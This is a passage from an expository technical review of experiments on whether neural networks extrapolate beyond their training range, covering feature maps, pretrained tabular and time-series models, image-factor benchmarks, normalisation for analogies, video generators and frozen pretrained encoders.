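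The same map is wrong for other functions. Aguilar and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ninth-degree polynomial that nearly equals the sine between −π and π. Outside that range, the predictions from sine and cosine coordinates were off from the polynomial by 99.8%. They also used SINDy, which looks for a short sum of terms from a fixed list, here the powers of x. SINDy had an error of 0.0% outside the range when fitted to the polynomial, but above 9,999% when fitted to the sine.

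### Pretrained models with fixed weights

TabPFN and TimesFM are large models that other researchers trained in advance, TabPFN for tables and TimesFM for forecasting time series. They take a user's examples as part of their input and predict without further training. Aguilar and colleagues changed only the columns they supplied, so the change in error can't come from different weights or training.

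TabPFN does not extrapolate beyond the inputs in its examples, and on raw x it did worse than the MLP. With the sine and cosine columns, every test row resembled rows among its examples, and its error fell from 226.2% to 0.1%.

TimesFM was already fairly accurate without help, probably because it had learned from many repeating series. But when the examples came from the polynomial, its forecast was still within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial. Pretraining had given TimesFM an assumption that suits many time series, and it applied that assumption even to the polynomial, where it was false.

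### The readout has to match

The readout still has to extrapolate with logarithms, unlike with the circle. Aguilar and colleagues tested logarithms on y = x², using 150 noisy training samples with x between 1 and 2 and test inputs between 2 and 10. In logarithms, the relationship is a straight line, log y = 2 log x.

| Model | Error outside, x and y | Error outside, log x and log y |
|---|---|---|
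| Linear regression | – | 3.2% |
| MLP | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| TabPFN | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| TimesFM | 77.7% | 28.3% |

Always returning 4, the largest true value in the training range, would give an error of about 90%. The MLP and TabPFN did little better with either representation. Linear regression succeeded because it continues a straight line, though it is sensitive to small errors in the slope. A slope of 2.01 instead of 2 makes the prediction at x = 10 about 2.3% too high, and this error grows with x.

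The same thing happened with measurements of real planets. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance a from its star and the star's mass M. With time in years, distance in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and mass in multiples of the Sun's, it is approximately

T² = a³/M, or log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets from a NASA catalogue with distances below 0.5 and tested on 481 with distances from 0.5 to 20.

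| Representation | Linear regression | MLP | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | 63.1% | 79.0% | 70.3% |
| log a, M | 14.1% | 58.2% | 20.8% |
| a, log M | over 9,999% | 86.1% | 7,188% |
| log a, log M | 3.8% | 60.9% | 27.6% |

With both logarithms, linear regression recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the true 1.5 and −0.5. The MLP was nearly as accurate as linear regression inside the training range (4.4% error against 4.2%), but its error outside the range was sixteen times as large as linear regression's. Astronomers often use Kepler's law to calculate a planet's orbital distance from its period, so the catalogue probably follows the law more closely than independent measurements would. That makes the 3.8% error less impressive as a discovery, but the comparison between the two readouts is still fair because both had the same data.

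The MLP did poorly partly because its tanh units level off far from the data. A ReLU network continues in a straight line, which is the right shape in these coordinates, so it might have done much better. The experiment therefore shows that the readout matters, but not that every MLP would fail here.

A chemical example gave the same pattern. The concentration x₁ changes at the rate F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂, where F, B and R are constants, and x₂ follows the same equation with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Training covered concentrations from 0.4 to 1.2, and testing extended to the rest of the range from 0 to 2. Given the product x₁x₂ as an extra input, linear regression recovered the constants and made no error outside the training range. An MLP with that input was off by 16.9%, and one with only the raw concentrations by 24.4%. SINDy succeeded from the raw concentrations because its list of terms included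 their product, so a model can supply structure that the input representation lacks.

Sometimes the linear readout fails where an MLP succeeds. For sin x · cos 2x, Aguilar and colleagues supplied the sines and cosines of x and 2x as inputs. The function equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the four inputs gives sin 3x. Outside the training range, linear regression was off by about 82% and the MLP by 2.5%. The readout has to be nonlinear for this function, but it doesn't have to extrapolate, because all the test inputs fall on the curve that the training inputs cover.

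### DNA and hospital slides

Two further experiments used problems that no short formula solves. In one, the task was to predict whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters codes for a protein. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers on DNA from baker's yeast and tested them on five other organisms, whose DNA contains different shares of the letters G and C. The standard version received the letters and their positions. A second version also measured patterns that repeat every three letters, because genes encode proteins in three-letter units called codons. A third version added counts of the codons that end a gene and the mix of amino acids the stretch would produce.

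The scores are the probability that the model ranks a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Organism | Share of G and C | Standard | With codon period | With all three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast (training organism) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
| *S. pombe*, another yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
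| *E. coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 65% | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| *P. falciparum*, a malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.905 | 0.960 |

The added features helped with every organism, but this is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the sine result. They raised the score by an average of 0.255 on the five new organisms and by 0.217 on yeast, the training organism, so most of the benefit was already present within the training range.

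The other experiment used microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which stain their slides differently. A ResNet-18 network learned to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals and was tested on slides from a fourth. One feature map redrew every image in the stain colours of a single training image, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light. The scores work as in the DNA experiment.

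| Treatment of the images | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 |
| Stain colours matched | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Each colour channel standardised within each image | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| One fixed colour change for all images | 0.998 | 0.631 |

Matching the stains moved the new hospital's average colour from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations away from the training average. The fixed colour change is a useful control because it altered the images without adapting to differences between hospitals, and it made the results worse. But simple standardisation worked at least as well as the physical model, so removing the colour difference was enough, even without correctly modelling its cause. These results come from only one new hospital.

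### Maps that are partly right

On the planet data, applying only half of the right input transformation can increase the error. Taking the logarithm of distance alone cut the linear model's error from 63.1% to 14.1%, but taking the logarithm of mass alone raised it above 9,999%.

Aguilar and colleagues studied this more systematically with a function of several angles. The function is a weighted sum of the average of the angles' sines (65%) and the product of those sines (35%). They trained on angles from 0 to 2π and tested with 2π added to each angle, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. With four angles and 4,096 training points, they replaced some of the angles with their sine and cosine and left the others as raw numbers.

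| Angles replaced | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.535 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

These are root-mean-square errors. Always predicting the average would give 0.246, so every incomplete map did worse than ignoring the input. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product, in which one wrong factor makes the result wrong. That explains why a partial map doesn't help, but not why replacing two angles was worse than replacing none. The experiment had only three runs per setting.

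Using slightly the wrong frequency was less harmful. With two angles, replacing θ with the sine and cosine of 0.9θ gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact map and 0.554 with no map. Adding 2π to an angle then moves it only nine tenths of the way around the circle, so the output is the one for an angle about 40 degrees smaller than the original. A frequency 2% too low gave an error of 0.052. Inside the training range, the map that was 10% off had a slightly lower error than the exact one (0.004 against 0.008), so the error there did not reveal the wrong frequency, as expected from Proposition 1.

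### How much data the right map needs

Even with the correct map, the training points must cover the region where the test points land. Aguilar and colleagues measured this on the hardest version of the task, where the function is the rescaled product of all the sines. They gave the MLP the exact map and varied the number of training points. The table shows R² on the shifted test points, where 1 is perfect and a negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

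| Training points | 4 angles | 6 angles | 8 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per angle | −0.78 (81 points) | −0.79 (729) | −0.67 (6,561) |
| 4 per angle | 0.66 (256) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.86 (65,536) |
| 5 per angle | 0.99 (625) | 0.99 (15,625) | not tested |

The points per angle multiply, so five per angle means 5⁴, or 625, points for four angles and 5⁸, or 390,625, for eight. Each added angle multiplies the number of points required by about four or five. In every case, R² was almost the same for test points inside the range as for those outside it, so the map had worked as intended and the MLP was failing to interpolate.

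The exponential growth applies to functions in which all the inputs interact. A function that adds up the sines was easy to learn with four points per angle. For the original mixture of average and product, 4,096 points were enough to reach an error of 0.008 with twelve angles. But the product of twelve sines is usually tiny and contributes only about 0.0055 to the function, so the MLP could have reached this error without learning the product.

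Noise in the training labels also limits how well the exact map works. With four angles and noise of 0.3, its error was 0.407, compared with 0.575 for raw angles. Both were worse than predicting the average.

### Was the answer supplied by hand?

Sarle's complaint about periodic units also applies to the sine and cosine map. Its first coordinate is the answer, so the readout only has to copy it. The map fixes the period, but the data determine the height and starting point, because a weighted sum of sin x and cos x can produce a sine with any values of these. The logarithms for planets likewise come from a law that Kepler published in 1619.

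This objection limits the conclusion, but the experiments are still useful. For the sine, everything except the representation was the same, including the error inside the training range, so the representation, rather than the number of layers or the optimiser, caused the difference outside that range. The experiments do not show whether a network could find a suitable representation by itself.

In one part of the angle experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave the MLP sines and cosines with trainable frequencies. These frequencies started at random values between 0.1 and 10, a range that includes the correct frequency, 1.

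| Number of angles | Raw angles | Learned frequencies | Exact map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.736 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.509 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.360 | 0.428 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.289 | 0.274 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.428 | 0.249 | 0.008 |

The errors are averages over 100 runs, measured outside the training range. Learning the frequencies reduced the error slightly in most cases but increased it with four angles, even though the network could have represented the right answer. With one angle, the standard deviation between runs was 0.492, which suggests that some runs came close to the right frequency and many did not. The MLP can fit the training data with the wrong frequencies, so training does little to correct them. Aguilar and colleagues deliberately chose wrong starting frequencies, so better starting values might improve the results.

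Choosing from a list of candidate maps is easier with some data from outside the training range. In a test on 35 pairings of functions and maps, SINDy's error outside the range was at most 0.00004 for the maps labelled correct and at least 0.096 for those labelled wrong. Choosing a map this way, like using the strip of data past the boundary, requires measurements from the region where the model is supposed to predict.

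A more general input encoding sometimes works even when the period isn't known. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, scaled each input to between 0 and 1 and gave an MLP its first 48 binary digits as separate inputs. After training on sin x from x = 0 to 70, about 11 cycles, the MLP continued the sine accurately from 70 to 100. When they instead supplied sines and cosines with the same range of frequencies (1, 2, 4, 8, ... cycles over the full scale), the predictions were accurate at first but then drifted. With x as a single number, the MLP couldn't fit even the training data.

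Every test input is a new combination of binary digits, but each digit has been both 0 and 1 in training. The slowest sine and cosine, however, trace a circle only once over the whole scale, so the test inputs fall on a part of the circle that training never covered.

The sine was an easier case than it looks because its period on the scaled axis is 0.0628, very close to 1/16. The fifth and later binary digits therefore give the position within a cycle almost directly. Powell and colleagues found that the network grouped inputs mainly by the fifth, sixth and seventh digits, which fits this explanation. But the method also worked, with larger errors, on sums of waves whose periods were not all close to a power of one half, so the sine's convenient period can't be the whole explanation.

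The code also limits how far the network can extrapolate. If training stops below the halfway point of the scale, the first digit is always 0 in training, and at the halfway point the predictions start again from the beginning. A modeller can move this point by rescaling the axis, but training must always extend past it, so the method can never reach twice as far as the training data. With only one or two cycles of training data, the network learned nothing resembling a sine, and it became accurate only at around seven. The experiment with (sin x, cos x) needed just one cycle because the modeller had already supplied the period.

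## Experiments with images and video: do learned representations extrapolate?

In the experiments with formulas, the network received the relevant quantity, such as an angle or a planet's distance, as a number. Given a picture of a heart, a network must first infer its width from thousands of pixels. If experimenters know the true factors behind every image, such as the heart's width, they can test whether the network also recovers widths larger than any in its training images.

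### A benchmark with known factors

Schott and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,000 models on four collections of images. Each collection contains every combination of its factor values.

- dSprites has 737,280 small black-and-white images of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position.
- Shapes3D has 480,000 drawings of an object in a room. The colours of the floor, wall and object vary, as do the object's size and type and the camera's angle.
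- MPI3D has about a million photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger, with different colours, positions and camera heights.
- CelebGlow has 216,000 computer-generated faces that vary in age, smile and how blond the hair is.

The models follow 17 approaches. Four learn a representation without factor labels and feed it to a small MLP readout. Ten are architectures trained directly on labelled images, including a plain MLP, convolutional networks and networks with built-in rotational symmetry. The other three are large image networks, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, that Schott and colleagues trained further on the new images.

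Each of four splits uses about 30% of the images for training. The random split picks them by chance. The interpolation split leaves out values at regular intervals, such as horizontal positions 2, 7 and 11 in dSprites. In the extrapolation split, dSprites models train on positions 0 to 24 and are tested on positions 25 to 31. In the composition split, every training image has at least one factor near the bottom of its range and no test image does, but every individual value appears somewhere in training.

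The score is R², where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the median score of the 17 approaches, and the last column gives the best score among them.

| Images | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Best extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| CelebGlow | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
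| MPI3D | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The gap between interpolation and extrapolation is clearest on Shapes3D. All 17 approaches scored at least 0.87 on interpolation, and none scored above 0.68 on extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that interpolation was easy because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read a colour from one fixed spot. The fixed positions didn't help with colours beyond the training range.

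The extrapolation scores are inflated because they average over all factors, and most factors in a test image are still within the training range. With the Shapes3D thresholds, an average of only 1.5 of a test image's six factors fall outside it. The thresholds are also close to the end of the scale, so models don't have to extrapolate far. On MPI3D, they trained on positions 0 to 35, and the test positions went no higher than 39.

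Interpolation also failed on MPI3D, but some of the gaps there were wide. For example, the camera has only three heights, so holding back the middle one leaves only the extremes. On dSprites, part of the error came from ambiguous labels, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. When Schott and colleagues restricted the rotations to less than 90 degrees, a convolutional network scored 1.00 on interpolation. Its extrapolation score was 0.78, the highest of any approach on those images.

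Pretraining on ImageNet had mixed effects. It raised the extrapolation score of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 0.22 to 0.54 on MPI3D, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.46 on Shapes3D. On computer-drawn versions of the MPI3D scenes, the score fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Most other results on the drawn scenes resembled those on the photographs, so photographic realism did not explain why MPI3D was hard. Schott and colleagues think the cause is the three-dimensional setting, in which objects turn and hide parts of themselves. Adding noise and blur to the training images did not significantly improve scores on average, and neither did changing a convolutional network's depth, regularisation or training time.

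### Where the errors are

To locate the errors, Schott and colleagues tested images with exactly one factor outside the training range, such as a heart larger than any in training but in a familiar position. The networks still predicted the position almost as well as after training on the random split, though results varied more between models. Nearly all the added error was in the predicted size. An unfamiliar factor therefore doesn't disrupt the whole representation, and someone who needs only the position can often still use the network.

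The models also made similar errors. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, any two models' predictions of the out-of-range factor had a correlation of at least 0.57. Their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower, so predictions tended to fall as the true value rose. Averaging several such networks would not remove the error, and their agreement would be a poor reason to trust them. CelebGlow was a partial exception, where some models' predictions had a weak positive correlation with the true values.

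A third measurement compares how far the prediction and the true value are from the training average:

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|.

Suppose the training positions run from 0 to 24, with an average of 12, and the true position is 30. A prediction of 24 gives r = 12/18, or 0.67, and a prediction of 12 gives 0. Across the supervised and pretrained models, r was mostly between 0 and 1. Schott and colleagues conclude that networks fall back towards the training average instead of extrapolating, much like the drift towards a constant in other image experiments. The ratio alone doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a network that predicted the edge of the training range would also have r below 1.

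### One number per factor

A popular idea for improving this is disentanglement, where each number in the representation stands for one factor. If one number gives the heart's width and another its position, a readout has little left to learn.

The four approaches without factor labels all aim at this. The β-VAE compresses each image to a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. The other three, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL, learn from pairs of images in which only one or a few factors have changed. For some of these methods, theorists have proved that training recovers the true factors, given infinite data and some assumptions, but the proofs cover only images like the training images.

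Schott and colleagues scored how well each representation separated the factors and compared this with the R² of its readout. Better-separated representations tended to give better predictions, with a correlation of 0.63, though this varied between collections and splits. But as a group, the four approaches had no advantage over ordinary supervised networks. On MPI3D, all four had negative extrapolation scores, between −0.04 and −0.32. SlowVAE was the best of all 17 on dSprites, at 0.67, but did badly on Shapes3D, at 0.33.

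They then removed the encoder and gave the readout the true factor values, a perfectly disentangled "oracle" representation. The readout only had to learn to copy its inputs or, in a second version, flip their signs. Its R² was at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation.

This places the fault in the encoder. The readout can extrapolate when its input goes beyond the training range, which fits the earlier result that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well under suitable conditions. But the encoder doesn't return a correspondingly larger number for a heart wider than any in training. A representation can separate the factors neatly for all the training images and still fail here, because training doesn't constrain the encoder's output for wider hearts.

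The oracle representation is also more exact than disentanglement usually requires, because it gives each factor on its true scale, up to a change of sign. Schott and colleagues did not test nonlinear rescalings, such as the cube of the width, or linear mixtures of the factors.

Two related benchmarks offer limited support for this. Schott and colleagues report that Montero and colleagues (2021) used dSprites and Shapes3D to test whether disentangled models could rebuild images with unfamiliar factor values, and found limited success. That test concerns the decoder, which draws the image, so it can't show on its own whether the encoder read the factors correctly. Dittadi and colleagues (2020) held back values of a single factor and, like Schott and colleagues, found a slight positive link between disentanglement and performance.

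### Keeping relations and discarding size

A task may depend only on the relation between objects, such as one being twice as wide as another. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) tested networks on such a task, using visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Each letter stands for a picture of a green square. One property of the square changes by some amount from A to B, and the network has to pick the picture D that differs from C by the same amount. It chooses from seven candidates, so guessing is right 14% of the time.

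The squares vary in brightness, size, horizontal position and vertical position, with 42 levels of each. Webb and colleagues divided the levels into six regions of seven. Region 1 contains small, dim squares in the upper left, and Region 6 contains large, bright ones in the lower right. The networks trained only on Region 1, so accuracy in Regions 2 to 6 shows how performance changes with distance from the training range.

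The network turns each picture into 256 numbers and passes the four sets of numbers, one after another, to a recurrent network that scores the candidate. Webb and colleagues added one step in between. For each of the 256 coordinates, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the four pictures in the problem and replaced each value z with

γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where training sets γ and β. They call this temporal context normalisation.

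Suppose one coordinate is the width, and the four squares have widths of 3, 5, 4 and 6. Subtracting the mean, 4.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.12, gives −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. Widths of 23, 25, 24 and 26 give the same four numbers, and so do 18, 30, 24 and 36. The recurrent network therefore receives familiar inputs even when the squares are far larger than any in training. A wrong candidate can still be detected. Replacing the 6 with an 8 gives −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60, where the step from the third number to the fourth is twice as large as the step from the first to the second.

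Webb and colleagues compared this with several other kinds of normalisation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Normalisation | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 4 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the four pictures of a problem | 99.1 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 61.6 |
| Over small groups of four different problems | 83.4 | 56.1 | 50.5 | 46.3 |
| Over the units of the recurrent network | 100.0 | 52.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
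| With averages from the training set | 99.9 | 33.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| None | 94.8 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 16.7 |

Without normalisation, the network was close to guessing from Region 3 onwards. In a second test, Webb and colleagues multiplied the training levels by 2 to 6, which also enlarged the differences between squares. Between a factor of 2 and a factor of 6, accuracy fell from 78% to 49% with normalisation and from 21% to 17% without it.

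Normalisation removes a shift or stretch in the encoder's numbers, but these tests shift the squares themselves. The arithmetic in the example, which suggests that accuracy should not fall at all, therefore applies only if the encoder's numbers are a linear function of width, brightness and position. The encoder had seen only Region 1, so this might not have held elsewhere. Webb and colleagues found that training with normalisation encouraged a linear arrangement that carried over to the test regions, though the remaining errors suggest that it carried over imperfectly.

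The step also raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on a harder analogy benchmark with several objects per picture. In another test, the network had to predict the next frame as a white square grew, shrank or moved. It was trained on squares with widths of 3 to 13 and tested on widths of 13 to 31. The mean squared error was 0.0056 with the step and 0.0675 with no normalisation. To draw the predicted square at the right size, the system had to multiply by σ and add μ back at the end. This test is less demanding than the analogies because the encoder had probably already seen the larger squares.

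The method requires knowing which pictures belong to the same problem. When Webb and colleagues normalised over groups of five pictures that cut across problems, accuracy fell to 55% in the training region and 32% in Region 6. The method also can't help with the task of Schott and colleagues, where a network has to output the size of one object in one image, because there is nothing to compare the object with and normalisation removes its absolute size.

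### More data and larger models

These experiments used small networks by current standards, so the failures might disappear with scale. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with video generators. (The first author, Bingyi Kang, is not the Kang of the earlier experiments on drift towards a constant.) They simulated coloured balls that move at constant speed, collide, or fall under gravity. A diffusion model, which produces video by gradually removing noise, received the first three of 32 frames and generated the rest. They trained these models from scratch on simulated videos, so they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the models had seen.

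They varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters, then measured the speed of the balls in the generated videos. For constant motion within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and data set to 0.012 with the largest, which is nearly perfect because the measuring method alone has an error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the 310-million-parameter model had an error of 0.427. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, which shows no clear trend. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. The extra videos all came from the same range of speeds, so they added no evidence about other speeds.

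Narrow gaps inside the training range caused far less trouble. In the collision task, Kang and colleagues left square holes in the region of starting speeds used to train the model on the two balls. The error in a hole surrounded by training data was about as low as in the training region, but the error outside the convex hull of the training speeds was large. With only two factors, the hull was a useful boundary between low and high error, unlike the hull of the pixels.

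With a wide gap, however, the results were different. After training on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, the model often made a ball of medium speed slow down or speed up until it resembled one of the two groups. The ball did not drift towards the average training speed of 2.5, in the middle of the gap. This is probably because a generator learns to produce plausible videos, and no training video showed a ball at that speed. A network trained with squared error to predict a single number can output the average even if no training example has that value.

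Kang and colleagues describe this as imitation of the nearest training case. In one test, they trained a model on videos of fast balls, including mirrored videos in which the balls moved from right to left. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction. A model trained without the mirrored videos never did this. In another test, the training videos showed red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball or a red square instead, the model turned the ball into a square or the square into a ball in all 1,400 cases. By comparing pairs of properties in this way, they found that the models matched training cases by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

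Later work suggests that the representation matters more here than model size. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) replaces the usual dense image features with a structured representation and learns how it changes over time. On five simple kinds of motion, the gap between its errors inside and outside the training range was less than a twentieth of the gap for a video diffusion model with 26 times as many parameters. After training only on red balls moving left to right, it correctly predicted a blue square moving right to left. These scenes are as simple as those of Kang and colleagues, and a structure that suits single moving shapes may not suit ordinary video.

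Current video generators train on far more varied footage, and nobody outside the companies knows its exact range. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, therefore tested unusual events instead of unusual values. They took 1,487 clips of real mishaps, such as a child about to stumble, cut each one at the moment when the mishap became unavoidable, and had existing generators continue it. Without further guidance, the generators tended to return the scene to a routine action. A text prompt describing what was about to happen brought the continuations closer to the real event. Another model had inferred that description from the same opening footage, so the footage evidently contained visual cues that the generators did not follow on their own.

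### New combinations

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Choosing four of eight kinds of object gives 70 combinations, of which they held back ten for testing. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
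|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos for 24% of the new ones, so model size also mattered. But the number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so their effects can't be separated from the table alone.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of more training images from the effect of more varied ones. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape, while showing it only some of the combinations. With three values of each property and one combination per value, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones after they quadrupled the number of training images. Showing more combinations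 worked much better. Accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance when training covered less than a tenth of all combinations, 60 to 80% at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most of the data sets once coverage passed three quarters.

The representation changed too. At high coverage, it was close to a sum of one vector for each property, so that

blue square ≈ blue circle + red square − red circle.

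Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is exactly such a sum, and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. Pixels follow the same additive pattern when no object hides another, which makes new combinations predictable there too, but here the network has learned the pattern.

Uselis and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, including DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. With two combinations per value, at least one model exceeded 90% on some property in each data set. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes and sizes, but no model was reliable on all properties. All the pretrained models did better on new combinations than a network trained from scratch, and all improved when their readout was trained on more combinations.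 These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images.

Additive structure alone is not enough for extrapolation. It lets a model combine the vector for "large" with the vector for "heart", but a size that never occurred in training has no vector. Predicting that vector would require the vectors for successive sizes to follow a simple rule, such as being equally spaced along a line.

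### Large pretrained models as fixed encoders

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that a learned representation can support prediction outside the range its readout was trained on. The task is to tell from one image the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The spheres' centres are at the same two pixels in every image, so the answer has to come from perspective, shading and shadows. Ding froze eight pretrained models and fitted a linear readout to each to predict the sine and cosine of the direction. For comparison, a small MLP received direct measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and positions.

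Ding trained the readouts on cameras along six circular paths, then tested them along four ellipses, parts of which lay far from any training camera. The table shows the average error in degrees for some of the models. Random guessing gives an error of 90 degrees.

| Input to the readout | Near training cameras | Far from training cameras |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, which rebuilds missing parts of images | 2.1 | 6.2 |
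| PixArt-α, an image generator | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Measured shapes and shadows (MLP) | 2.4 | 63.4 |

The measurements were as good as the learned representations near the training cameras. Far from those cameras, seven of the eight pretrained models had errors that stayed between 6 and 8 degrees, whatever their training objective, while the MLP's error was about ten times as large.

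As Ding points out, the readout goes outside its training range here. The pretrained models may well have seen similar viewpoints in their training images, whereas the encoders that Schott and colleagues trained without pretraining had never seen a value from the test range. The two results are therefore compatible. An encoder trained on broad data can let a readout trained on a narrow range work beyond that range, a benefit of pretraining that Xu and colleagues proposed. The test positions also seem to be partly new combinations of direction, height and distance, because the readout had seen similar directions at other heights and distances.

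The success depended on what was in the scene. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, or with cubes lined up with the pair, readouts of PixArt-α and DINOv2 remained accurate near the training cameras but failed far from them. The visible top of a cylinder is a good clue to direction along the training paths, but it also changes with camera height. A linear readout can rely on that clue without increasing its training error. With scanned household objects in realistic light, the image generators PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 had errors above 90 degrees far from the training cameras. MAE and an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, extrapolated best. Even readouts that Ding fitted separately to each pair of objects did not extrapolate, although they were accurate to a few degrees near their own training cameras.

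## Experiments comparing self-supervised training objectives

Ding's linear readouts probably worked on viewpoints far from those in their own training data because the encoders had been pretrained on images from similar viewpoints. If so, the breadth of the unlabelled data mattered, but the training objective may not have. Experimenters comparing objectives can settle this only if they know which viewpoints the pretraining data included.

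### Two routes past the labelled range

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways self-supervised learning could help. The unlabelled data may extend past the labelled range, so that the encoder learns useful nonlinear steps there. Alternatively, the representation may place inputs from outside the labelled range next to inputs from inside it, so that the readout only has to interpolate.

Training an encoder on unlabelled images that cover a wider range than the labelled ones doesn't guarantee that a linear readout extrapolates correctly. Suppose the labelled images show hearts 10 to 20 pixels wide, and the unlabelled ones show hearts 10 to 40 pixels wide. If the encoder returns a number proportional to the width, a linear readout fitted to the labelled hearts also predicts the correct width for a 40-pixel heart. If the encoder returns the logarithm of the width, a line through the labelled values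 at 10 and 20 predicts only 30 pixels for that heart, because each doubling of the width adds 10 to the prediction.

The encoder extrapolates in neither case, because it was trained on hearts of every width up to 40 pixels. A heart 60 pixels wide would be outside its training range, just as it would be for a network trained only on small hearts. Unlabelled data with wider hearts therefore extend the training range rather than enabling extrapolation beyond it. This is useful because unlabelled images cost much less than labelled ones.

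Like the sine and cosine map, a representation that places new inputs next to familiar ones helps only if both have the same answer. For example, placing a 30-pixel heart next to a 15-pixel heart suits a readout that predicts shape, but not one that predicts width.

An experiment can distinguish these explanations by training two encoders and keeping all the labels within one range. The confined encoder trains on unlabelled data from the labelled range only, while the wide encoder trains on the same amount of unlabelled data spread over both the labelled range and the test range. If only the wide encoder supports prediction outside the labelled range, the benefit comes from its data covering the test range. If the confined encoder also supports it, the experimenters can check whether its representations of the test inputs lie among those of the training inputs. If they do, the readout is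 interpolating; if they don't, the encoder has extrapolated correctly beyond its training data. Repeating the experiment with each training objective would show whether the objective matters.

None of the experiments below trains both a confined and a wide encoder. For images, the closest substitute is to compare the confined encoders that Schott and colleagues trained without factor labels with Ding's encoders, which were probably wide. Ding's encoders gave better results, which suggests that broad data matters more than any particular objective, but the studies also differ in their tasks and network sizes.

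### What each objective keeps

A readout can predict a factor only if the encoder has kept it, and the objectives differ in what they reward.

Reconstruction training with squared error weights every pixel equally. If black is 0 and white is 1 in a 100-by-100 image, leaving out a white object of 100 pixels on a black background adds 100 × 1² = 100 to the error. Leaving out a faint texture that changes every pixel by 0.1 adds 10,000 × 0.1², which is also 100. Encoding the texture therefore reduces the error as much as encoding the object, even if only the object matters for later tasks.

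A representation can contain useful information even when that information makes up only a small part of it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, examined VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos, after training it on simulated fluid flow. They averaged its representation over space and kept the 16 directions in which it varied most. The position of the frames within the input clip accounted for 94.5% of the variation in these directions. A suitable readout could still recover the fluid's viscosity accurately.

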